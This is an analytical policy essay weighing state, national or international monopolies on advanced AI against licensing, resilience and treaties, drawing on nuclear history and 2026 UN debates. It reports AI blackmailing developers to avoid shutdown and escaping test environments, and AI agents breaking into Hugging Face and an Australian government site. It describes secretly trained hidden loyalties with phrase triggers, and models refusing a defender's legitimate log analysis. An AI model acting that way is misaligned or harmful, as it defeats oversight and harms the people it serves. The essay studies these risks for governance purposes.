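Fiction writers are no longer alone in suggesting that an AI company could overpower states. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that armies may come to depend wholly on AI to protect them from other AI, and that the leading developer could gain unprecedented power. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* suggests that companies with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power.

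However, Weber's principle supports state control over advanced AI rather than a state monopoly. Private companies make fighter jets and missiles, and the state decides who may buy them and when to fire them. By analogy, a government could let companies build advanced AI under strict licences. The argument for a monopoly depends on the further claim that AI is dangerous even before its maker sells it. A missile maker cannot easily overthrow the government with its own stock, because it also needs soldiers, fuel and targets, whereas a company with a superintelligence might need very little else.

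The principle also best supports national monopolies, because Weber's definition of a state includes a territory and no world state exists. An American who accepts the argument has a reason to put AI under the control of the US government, but not to share that control with China.

#### Shareholders

Companies have a duty to make money for their owners, and delay costs money. Schneier and Sanders point out that OpenAI and Anthropic were founded by people who feared other companies would develop AI carelessly, and that both were then drawn into the same competition for profit. Türk, the UN's human rights chief, complained that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI", according to Gizmodo's *UN Human Rights Chief Says a ‘Handful of Men’*.

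A government laboratory could leave a finished model unused, which is an argument for public ownership, whether by one state or by many. The argument justifies a ban on private developers only if they would otherwise draw the public laboratory into a race, which is likely if they can offer the army a better model. But governments have pressures of their own, above all the fear of a rival's army, and a monopolist could abuse its power.

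#### Fewer projects

A monopoly would reduce the number of places from which a thief could steal a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project has a 10% chance a year of losing its weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one project loses its weights in a year is 57% with eight projects (1 − 0.9⁸), 19% with two, and 10% with one. However, the only laboratory would attract more spies. If that doubled its risk to 20%, it would be no safer than two national laboratories. Better security is therefore a good reason to go from eight projects to two, but a weak reason to go from two to one.

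If the United States and China each merged their companies into one national project, the companies would stop competing with each other, but the two governments would be in the same position as the two states in the invented game, where each does better by racing. Only a joint laboratory would leave neither government with an opponent to race. Separate national projects might even make the race worse. Beijing already has reason to see American laboratories as part of a national-security project, as The Cairo Review argues, and an official takeover would remove any doubt. Outlook Business quotes a warning that leaders who fear a rival's "AI-enabled strategic monopoly on power" may resort to sabotage or attacks on data centres.

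National ownership has one advantage for later talks, because two governments that run their own laboratories can promise to slow down without first passing a law or winning a court case against a company.

The strength of the case also depends on how quickly a lead grows. Open Forum's *Gods and demons* argues for nationalisation because AI can increasingly write the software for its own successors, so a company with a small lead could soon be impossible to catch. If so, the same is true of a country. The Kenyan or Indian government would then have little reason to prefer an unbeatable American state to an unbeatable American company, and a strong reason to want a joint project.

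#### Simpler inspections

Emery-Xu and colleagues add an argument that applies only to an international monopoly. Under a treaty that lets countries keep large data centres, inspectors must work out what each one is computing, which may expose commercial and military secrets. If only one organisation may own such centres, inspectors just have to check that nobody else has one. Finding another large cluster would prove a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

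This would be an improvement, but the same chips also run search engines, weather forecasts and ordinary AI services, so an authority that owned every large cluster would control much of the digital economy. If it left some clusters privately owned, it would still need a compute cap and inspectors to enforce the cap.

### The Baruch Plan

The argument that a monopoly would make inspections simpler dates from 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That March, a committee led by Dean Acheson, the deputy head of the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published a plan for international control. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb, was the plan's main author, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

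The committee concluded that inspection alone could not provide security. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. If countries owned such plants, inspectors would have to judge what each government intended, and governments that distrusted each other would dispute every finding. The committee's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) therefore divided nuclear work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities and proposed that an international authority carry out the dangerous ones. The authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines (Los Alamos National Laboratory) and its processing and enrichment plants (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). A government that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules even if it wanted the uranium only for electricity.

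The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have clear warning and still have plants of their own. This was an early version of the idea that a joint laboratory should be easy for the great powers to disable.

#### What Baruch added

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His proposal kept the authority, which would have "managerial control or ownership" of everything potentially dangerous to world security and the power to license and inspect the rest (Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*). But he insisted on "immediate, swift and sure punishment" of violators. Evatt sent those words to the Australian government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. Under Baruch's proposal, no permanent member of the Security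 Council would be able to veto the punishment.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that it would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy their existing ones. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began, while the United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs.

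#### Why it failed

Each order favoured the country that proposed it. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, it would have had no protection against a secret Soviet programme. If controls had come first, foreign officials would have entered Soviet mines and laboratories while only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union would also have lost its veto in a UN where most members sided with Washington. Nuremberg Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), which is hostile to the plan, stresses that inspections would have been independent of the Security Council and subject to majority decisions.

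Better drafting might not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union already had a bomb programme. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

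A joint AI laboratory would face the same dispute over who gives up what first, but the United States and China are more evenly matched in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946. The United States had about nine bombs that summer and the Soviet Union had none, so they could not disarm in equal steps. If the United States and China each had 20 large data centres today, they could each hand over two a month to the consortium. If one side cheated after five months, both would still have ten, and the cheat would gain a lead of two at most. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise expect countries to agree on limits more easily before one of them is far ahead. Such an exchange would work for hardware but not for models, which either side could secretly copy.

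### The American Atomic Energy Acts

While Baruch was proposing a world monopoly, Congress was creating a national one through the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. A new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the wartime bomb project and took ownership of all fissionable material in the country. It also owned every plant that could produce such material, with minor exceptions for research. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons.

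Private firms and universities still did most of the work. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, a subsidiary of Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. They worked for the Commission, which owned what they made. A government that nationalised AI could use the same arrangement and might keep more engineers than if it made them all civil servants.

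The monopoly kept the bomb out of private hands but did little to keep it from other governments. It also upset America's ally Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. The Act cut Britain off from most American nuclear information, and the British government tested its own bomb in 1952. An American AI project that shut out allies could similarly push them to start rival projects.

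#### Why Congress opened the monopoly in 1954

By the early 1950s, American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, but the 1946 Act prevented them. Foreign competition strengthened their case, as the Soviet Union connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in June 1954 and Britain was building a larger one. President Eisenhower also wanted to share peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries. In August 1954 he signed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies own reactors under licence. The government has always kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons, and it remained the sole owner of reactor fuel until 1964, lending it to the companies.

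Licences alone did not bring investors into nuclear power. Insurers would cover only about $60 million for an accident, far less than it might cost, so in 1957 Congress limited the companies' liability and promised up to $500 million of public money. If the possible damage from AI is too large for insurers, the compulsory insurance that Bengio wants for AI companies could end the same way, with a government that wants the industry carrying the risk itself.

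The Commission also had a conflict of interest, since it was supposed to promote nuclear power as well as keep it safe. Critics complained about this for years, and in 1974 Congress split the Commission and gave the safety work to a separate regulator. A state that owned the only AI laboratory would have the same conflict unless someone else decided whether its models were safe.

Congress could open the nuclear monopoly because the civilian and military parts were fairly easy to separate. The fuel in an ordinary American power reactor contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, and the government kept the enrichment plants. A frontier AI model's useful and dangerous abilities can't be separated this way, because the same weights that help a hospital write software can help an attacker break into the hospital's systems. A state that let companies hold the weights would be giving them both.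 It could instead keep the weights and sell supervised access, much as the Atomic Energy Commission leased out its uranium.

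## Objections to centralised control, and the replies

The most serious objection to a state monopoly on the best model weights is that a leader could use them to stay in office illegally, for example by monitoring crowds or breaking into opponents' email. The American government once kept all the country's reactor fuel to itself, but uranium is far less useful for this purpose. Other objections also apply to treaties and to agencies that own no AI.

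### Abuse of power

Coups and dictatorships have always needed many helpers. Soldiers have to fire and clerks have to process the arrests, and any of them can refuse or talk to a journalist. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the helpers' work.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, so nobody is left to refuse his orders. Someone inside a laboratory could secretly train a model to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone, and the model could pass that loyalty on when it helps build its successor. Or a small group could keep the strongest systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons against opponents with much weaker ones.

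In an invented example, an illegal plan needs 100 officials, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that the plan stays secret is 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰). If AI does enough of the work that the plan needs only five officials, that chance rises to 90%.

This could happen with one AI developer or with ten, but the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons why a single project makes it easier. A company with competitors has to sell something close to its best model or lose customers, which gives many people access to strong AI, whereas a monopolist can keep its best model to itself. Competitors also employ people with the skill and the motive to find a secret loyalty in another company's system. And a single project would probably be closer to the government than any one of several projects, because the president would not have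 to deal with the others.

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would be "probably net bad". Its researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, and accept that a higher figure might change their minds. The conclusion also depends on how bad one considers each outcome. Suppose a merger cut the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, because companies stopped racing, but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 3. The merger would then be worthwhile only to someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is less than two-thirds as bad as the catastrophe.

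The note assumes that China keeps its own project, so it applies most directly to national ownership and exclusive contracts. A joint laboratory that included China would remove the last competitor, but China, as a part-owner, would have strong reason to stop an American president from misusing it. An inspection agency that held no models would not give anyone the means to stage a coup. A ban on superintelligence would deny those means to everyone who obeyed it, but a government that secretly built it anyway would have a monopoly with no safeguards.

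The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of the company's models shows, on a small scale, how an independent company can resist a government. Anthropic sued after the government labelled it a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by retaliating against it, and had denied it due process, according to Gizmodo. Soon afterwards a senior defence official wrote that the label still applied, and a second case was continuing. The ruling therefore gave Anthropic only partial protection, but under a state monopoly there might have been no independent company to sue.

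### Designs against abuse

Defenders of a joint project respond by proposing rules for who controls it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes seriously the possibility that the first project to develop AGI could lead to a world government. If so, the paper argues, a coalition of democracies would be better placed to run the project than a company or a single state. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes. Countries outside the coalition would get major benefits and credible assurances that the project would not violate their sovereignty later.

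Suppose the United States has 40% of the votes, ten partners have 6% each, and releasing a model requires two-thirds. The United States would need five partners (40 + 30 = 70), and all ten partners together (60) could not release a model without it. Under these rules, an American president could not use the project alone. But if the laboratory were in the United States, American soldiers could seize it before the other members had met. A coalition of democracies would also leave out China, which would then have a strong reason to keep racing.

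Vetoes have a similar weakness. The digital keys that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, one for each great power, could stop a training run from starting, but not a host government from copying a finished model and running it elsewhere. Spreading the data centres among the members, as the 1946 plan spread its nuclear plants, would limit what one government could train after a seizure, but would help little with finished models, which need only a few chips to run.

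Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties, but observing a model's behaviour would not be enough. A loyalty might appear only after a particular four-word phrase, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ such phrases. Auditors testing a million a second would need about 317 years to try them all. They would do better to examine the training data and the records of who changed the model. Each member state could send its own auditors, so that no one government chose them all. However, giving more people that much access would increase the risk that one of them steals the model.

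Publication is less risky, because a project can publish its test results without its weights. Forethought suggests more openness about what a central project's systems can do and how dangerous they are, and limits on the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. It also describes a much smaller monopoly, limited to initial training and safety tests. Private companies would get access to models nearly as good as the best, adapt them and compete for customers, so most of the world would depend less on the goodwill of one laboratory.

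An expiry date would force the members to vote to renew the monopoly instead of leaving it in place out of habit. Rome limited its dictators to six months, and the limit held for centuries, until Sulla and then Julius Caesar, generals with their own armies, took the office without it. A laboratory that had built superintelligence would likewise be powerful enough to ignore the end of its mandate. The members would also need something to replace the monopoly. Forethought has proposed that when AI crosses defined thresholds, the United States should pause frontier development for one month and convene other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time to draft treaties, even in an emergency.

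Forethought's researchers have not seen a plan they consider nearly robust enough, and they ask what would make a very powerful project keep to its own checks. Competition restrains a company regardless of its policy, while a project without competitors can change its policy to remove the restraint. This objection seems right about votes, vetoes and expiry dates once the project has built something that can overpower its members, but these checks are more useful before then, when the members can still cut off the money and the electricity. Limits on a monopoly would therefore have to be in force from its first day, and the members would have to be willing to shut it down early, on incomplete evidence.

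### Would a few companies be safer?

Even without a monopoly, power over AI might still be in very few hands. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, complained of this to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September 2026. In UN Geneva's recording, *HRC63* (2026), he asks where the action on AI governance is and says that "delay only benefits the massive tech companies, their owners and enablers". He also says that the few men with power over AI talk about freedom but mean little more than the freedom to exploit people's data.

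Türk also shared the fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He considered an AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. He wanted "cast iron guarantees" of safety and said he would write to the AI companies. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host them or belong to their supply chains to agree on red lines, with independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry.

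He did not ask for a state monopoly, and other parts of the speech show why a human rights official might hesitate to. He said that digital surveillance was becoming a more powerful tool of repression in several countries, naming Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, and he criticised what governments do in the name of national security. Those governments would be members of any body open to the whole UN.

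Companies and states have different kinds of power. A company can lose its customers, and a government can tax it, fine it or take away its licence, but the public cannot vote out its chief executive. An executive could also use the mechanisms that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, for example by putting a secret loyalty into a model that the army later buys. Türk's argument is therefore a good reply to the view that freedom from state control is enough to prevent abuse. It supports public control over several developers better than it supports replacing them with one. If three licensed companies build frontier models and an agency inspects them, each company has experts who can expose misconduct at the others, and the state can still punish all three. However, the companies may keep racing.

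### One project, one set of mistakes

A monopoly could make mistakes even if it were honest. If the only laboratory relies on a faulty safety test, every model that passes may have the same fault, and nobody outside will have a comparable system in which to find it. An outsider may notice what a developer has missed, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Forethought adds that competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

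An international agency could make the same kind of error with a single testing standard, and treaty negotiators could make it with one badly chosen compute threshold.

The best reply is that more projects also mean more chances of a fatal accident. Suppose a laboratory working alone has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake. Two laboratories that ignore each other have a combined chance of about 4%. If each reviews the other's plans and catches half of the fatal mistakes, the combined chance falls back to about 2%. Two laboratories are safer than one only if they catch more than half, and eight would have to catch more than seven-eighths. Companies that hide their plans from each other are unlikely to catch that many.

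But the people who check an AI project do not have to build AI themselves. A monopoly could pay a second team, with its own director and budget, to attack the first team's models and try to refute its safety case. Member states could run testing institutes that use different methods, each with the right to delay a release. These checks would add independent judgement without creating another source of accidents. However, a single builder could still spend ten years on a design that will never be safe while nobody tries a different one. The objection is strong against a project that checks its own work, but having to satisfy outsiders would answer much of it.

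### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the strategy of keeping powerful AI away from most people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call this strategy nonproliferation and say it includes licences to build or distribute powerful AI, export controls, and bans on publishing model weights. They want governments to invest instead in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

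They first argue that AI is hard to keep scarce. The methods for building capable models are widely known and costs keep falling, so a restriction would need unprecedented cooperation between states and would still not stop everyone. Their follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that nuclear controls could rely on enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. A society that depends on one chokepoint is therefore badly exposed when a technical breakthrough makes powerful models cheap, especially if it has neglected its other defences.

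Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is cybersecurity. Companies responded to computer worms by improving their browsers and operating systems, patching faster and paying outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not respond by restricting access to the internet. Automated tools for finding flaws are free to download and have outperformed people for years. They became standard for defenders, who know their own systems better than an attacker does. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, and that at one time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. To guard against biological weapons, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

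An example with invented numbers shows how much these defences could add. Suppose a restriction keeps 90% of would-be attackers from getting a dangerous model, and an attack must also get past four independent defences, each of which stops half of the attempts.

| Protection | Attacks that succeed | If the restriction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction only | 10% | 100% |
| Four defences only | 6% | 6% |
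| Both | 0.6% | 6% |

The defences alone do better than the restriction and keep working if it fails. Both together do best, so the example supports funding resilience without giving up restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that limits on access may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also concede that governments have put too little into resilience. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

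One can accept the case for resilience without believing that AI is an ordinary technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that premise but accepts that the policy conclusions may be right, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. The case for resilience also does not rule out all regulation. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

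Resilience is a much less convincing defence against a superintelligence that people cannot control. A hospital can patch its software against a known kind of attack, but nobody knows what would protect it from an opponent that was better than its defenders at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor call this danger speculative, because more research could show that the true risk is zero. They accept that wider access and open models might make a superintelligence harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. They also say that nobody can put a meaningful probability on the danger. If so, nobody can be confident in either banning open models or publishing them.

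### Open models and the Hugging Face case

An open-weight model has public weights, so users can study and adapt it, and no foreign company or government can cut them off. Competition from open models also limits what the leading companies can charge. However, users can remove the safeguards. Either a state monopoly or a strict compute cap would end new open models at the frontier.

Supporters of open models can point to the attack in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company wanted to use AI to analyse its log of the attacking agents' actions. It first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the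 usual days, and it sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company's systems.

The models that refused "a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to a later report described by Fortune. Some accounts, including Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) and one by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), also credit the Chinese model with detecting the attack. Hugging Face's own disclosure credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis afterwards. It says that AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, but doesn't name the model used.

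The case shows that a rule blocking dangerous-looking text can hinder a defender while the attacker ignores it. It is much weaker evidence that everyone should have the weights of every frontier model. The safeguard could not distinguish defenders from attackers, and a provider could solve that by verifying security teams in advance and giving them fewer restrictions. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", even though its business is hosting open models. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* also accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

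It is also a single case, and the victim had unusually skilled staff and its own hardware. A hospital might not manage to run such a model during an attack. The attacking agents ran on OpenAI's closed models, so keeping weights secret had not prevented the attack, but we cannot tell from this case how many attackers would use equally capable open weights.

Verified access would still leave defenders dependent on the provider. If the provider were a state monopoly, a Kenyan bank under attack might have to ask a foreign government for help, possibly the one it suspected of the attack. The bank's best protection would be to have a fairly strong model of its own ready beforehand. A compromise is to publish models after a delay, once defenders have had the newer ones for a while. Forethought has suggested making the leading project sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth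 of its best model's effective computing power, a measure that includes improvements in algorithms. If the leader's effective computing power grew tenfold a year, these models would be about a year behind. The delay could not be fixed, though, because at some level of ability even a year-old model would be too dangerous to release. A safety-first policy would then have to keep its weights secret, even though this would hurt defenders.

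### Capture by the leading companies

Regulators sometimes end up serving the companies they regulate. Safety rules can work to the advantage of the leading AI companies, because a fixed cost is hardest on small competitors. If a licence costs $50 million a year, a company with sales of $50 billion spends 0.1% of its sales on the licence, while a newcomer with sales of $100 million spends half. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting who may build AI increases market concentration, which in their view makes the ordinary dangers of AI worse.

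A compute cap that spares existing models, like the one in the November 2025 draft treaty, could protect the leading developers even without lobbying. Whoever owned the best models when the cap took effect could sell them for years without worrying that a newcomer would train a better one. Under a monopoly by exclusive contract, the contractor would be even safer, because the state would have nobody else to buy from.

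An agency would struggle to hire independent staff. Most people who can examine frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, or might like to, and an examiner who hopes for a job at one of those companies has a reason to be lenient. The agency would also need the companies' help to design its tests.

The standard reply is that companies profit from weak rules too. Türk thought that delay benefited them, and some opponents of California's AI safety bill were, in Narayanan and Kapoor's words, "self-interested companies". A company's support or opposition is therefore weak evidence of whether a rule is good, and a more useful question is who pays to comply. A licence that applies only to the largest training runs costs a small developer nothing until it wants to compete at the frontier, and public money could then pay for its tests. Governments could also require companies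 that benefit from a cap to sell access at a regulated price.

Governments could make examiners wait before taking jobs in the industry, and could publish the examiners' findings. Narayanan and Kapoor want several regulators, ideally competing, so that a company has to win over more than one. Competition could backfire if developers can choose the most lenient regulator, so it would be safer to let any of them stop a release and none approve it alone. With such rules, capture seems manageable for an agency, but it is harder to manage under a monopoly, where the regulator and the owner may answer to the same minister.

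### Liberty

Enforcing a limit on AI could mean monitoring private computers and research. In their follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor name three features that make a government measure "extraordinary" and so in need of a stronger justification. The measure restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that someone else might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency order.

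Critics of centralised control fear that restrictions would keep growing. A government that restricts open weights may also have to restrict online access to capable models, then license every release, and then control where researchers may travel. The critics ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

Their best example is encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. The American government feared that criminals would use it, so it restricted exports, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations eventually removed most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. If the government had succeeded in the 1990s, it would have weakened one of the main defences against today's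 cyberattacks.

The comparison with encryption is limited because encryption can help a criminal hide a crime but not endanger everyone. Governments already license work with dangerous pathogens and explosives before anyone has been hurt, and few people consider this tyranny. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But people who never agreed to bear a risk of catastrophe can reasonably reject a company's belief that its model is safe. The principle therefore supports asking both sides for evidence.

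How much a limit restricts liberty depends mainly on how many people it affects. Suppose inspectors monitor 100,000 sites, of which 10 are cheating, and they catch 99% of cheats but wrongly accuse 1% of honest owners. They would accuse about 1,000 honest owners to find about 10 cheats. If they monitored only the 1,000 largest sites, they would wrongly accuse about 10 owners. A limit that applies only to big data centres is therefore fairly easy to defend. The owners are companies, and inspectors could often measure electricity use and network connections without seeing what the customers are doing.

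Limits on research, such as those in the November 2025 draft, are far harder to justify. Ratification by elected parliaments would answer the complaint that governments were bypassing the normal process, though not for the emergency cuts to the training limit that the draft allows. A narrower proposal from Forethought would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI that can do AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting, but its author is unsure whether developers can separate the two.

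A few safeguards would make both kinds of limit more acceptable. Inspectors could be required to get a judge's warrant before reading private files or research notes, researchers could appeal to a court against a ban on publication, and the agency could publish how often it searched and what it found. Better algorithms would push inspections towards smaller clusters, so parliaments could also let the powers lapse every few years unless they renewed them. A government that wanted to search smaller computers would then have to make its case again with up-to-date evidence.

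## What the major powers accept and refuse

Warrants, appeals and expiry dates matter only if governments first agree on a limit. In 2026 the United States rejected any global control of AI. China supported a role for the UN without committing to admit inspectors. Both governments were more willing to accept arrangements that left decisions to them or their companies.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

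As president of the Security Council in September 2026, France called a high-level meeting on AI, which its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond human control*, a European diplomat gave another reason, that algorithms interacting with each other might one day start a war.

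On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

#### What the four speakers wanted

Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. Besides licences and insurance, he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

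The definition matters. Suppose an agent sends one harmless message out of a closed test environment. If an American company reports this and a Chinese company with the same problem does not, the American company's honesty makes it look more dangerous, which gives it a reason not to report the next incident.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it (give it the aims they intend), monitor it and keep it safe. He also asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to warn each other about new weaknesses.

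Altman's first principle is close to a strict safety minimum and would apply before a system exists, but he did not say who would judge the evidence. OpenAI believed it had isolated its agents before they attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that relied on the company's own judgement would probably have allowed that test, whereas Bengio's licences would leave the decision to someone other than the company.

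Amodei wanted to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify what frontier models can do and common standards for testing them. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he wanted international reporting of serious safety incidents. Most states already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, so the ban would be the easiest of these measures to sign. Verification would be difficult, as it has been for the Convention.

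Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, stressed the use of AI in defence and told the Council that his company had relied on a Chinese model after the July attack.

Reports of the meeting mention no request for a compute cap or a state monopoly. Altman and Amodei also asked the world to prevent any one company or country from holding all the power of AI (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). An exclusive international laboratory might satisfy that request if every country really shared control of it, but an American or Chinese monopoly would not.

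#### France and Britain

Barrot told the Council that AI's abilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He wanted states to write rules together within the UN. Taken literally, this would put safety first, because developers would have to slow down whenever that ability fell behind. He did not name a body that would measure the gap or order the slowdown.

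Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company heads that the world could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster. He thinks people will get AI's full benefits only once regulation is in place. That means safety comes first in time, but it doesn't settle how much benefit a government should give up for safety.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said developing countries should not merely receive standards they had too little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

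### Why the United States refuses

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He was willing to talk, but he would not let talks "drift towards global governance". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His administration now calls AI "superintelligence" regardless of its abilities.

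In February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports. He held the same position after the events of the summer.

One reason for refusal is economic growth. Trump expects AI to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and said he would not stifle it, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also thinks the danger is exaggerated, and compared the warnings with predictions about climate change that he considers false. If AI brings that much growth, a long pause would be very expensive, but that is a poor reason to refuse a duty to report incidents, which would hardly delay anything.

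Trump also wants to keep the American lead over China, which gives him a reason to oppose a common compute cap even if inspections worked perfectly. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and both countries accept a cap at the current American level. American developers would have to stop there, and Chinese developers would catch up 12 months later. Freezing each country at its own level would preserve the lead, but China would have little reason to agree to it. Other safety measures would reduce the American lead by less. With a 12-month lead, the United States could spend three months testing each new model and still be ahead.

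Kratsios's remaining reason is distrust of international bureaucracy. In New Delhi he warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control", and in the Council he said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He is right that the UN lacks the technical staff to examine a frontier model, but governments would learn a good deal about these models by testing them. The call by heads of government asked for testing first and a new institution later.

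The Security Council cannot force anything on the United States, which has a veto. The drift that Kratsios fears is more likely to happen through markets. Governments could agree on a voluntary testing standard at the UN and then write it into their own laws, which the United States could not veto. American companies would then have to meet the standard to sell in those countries.

Kratsios suggested that international bodies share best practices and help countries build their own expertise. He also offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. On domestic oversight, Trump said his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, though prosecutors normally act only after someone has broken a law.

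### What China supports

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to give development and security equal importance and to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He had taken the same approach in 2024. It is more favorable to the UN than the American position, but it doesn't put safety first.

He spent much of his speech on the distribution of power. He accused "certain major Powers", apparently the United States, of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, and objected to blocs that press other countries not to use Chinese technology. He warned that such blocs would endanger security by creating incompatible technical standards. He said countries should promote open-source AI instead, and large technology companies should submit to the law and to public oversight.

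These principles suit Chinese companies. Their models have gained users abroad, partly because they often cost less than American ones, so the companies would gain customers if each country chose its own technology. Fu's warning about incompatible standards is still reasonable, and Guterres had given a similar one earlier in the year. Open publication fits less well with safety, because it cannot be undone.

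At home, China regulates algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. The United States under Trump has argued that it needs no new laws specifically for AI. China's rules show that a country can regulate its AI industry and still compete at the frontier. However, labeling only helps readers identify AI-generated text and doesn't prevent an AI agent from breaking into a server.

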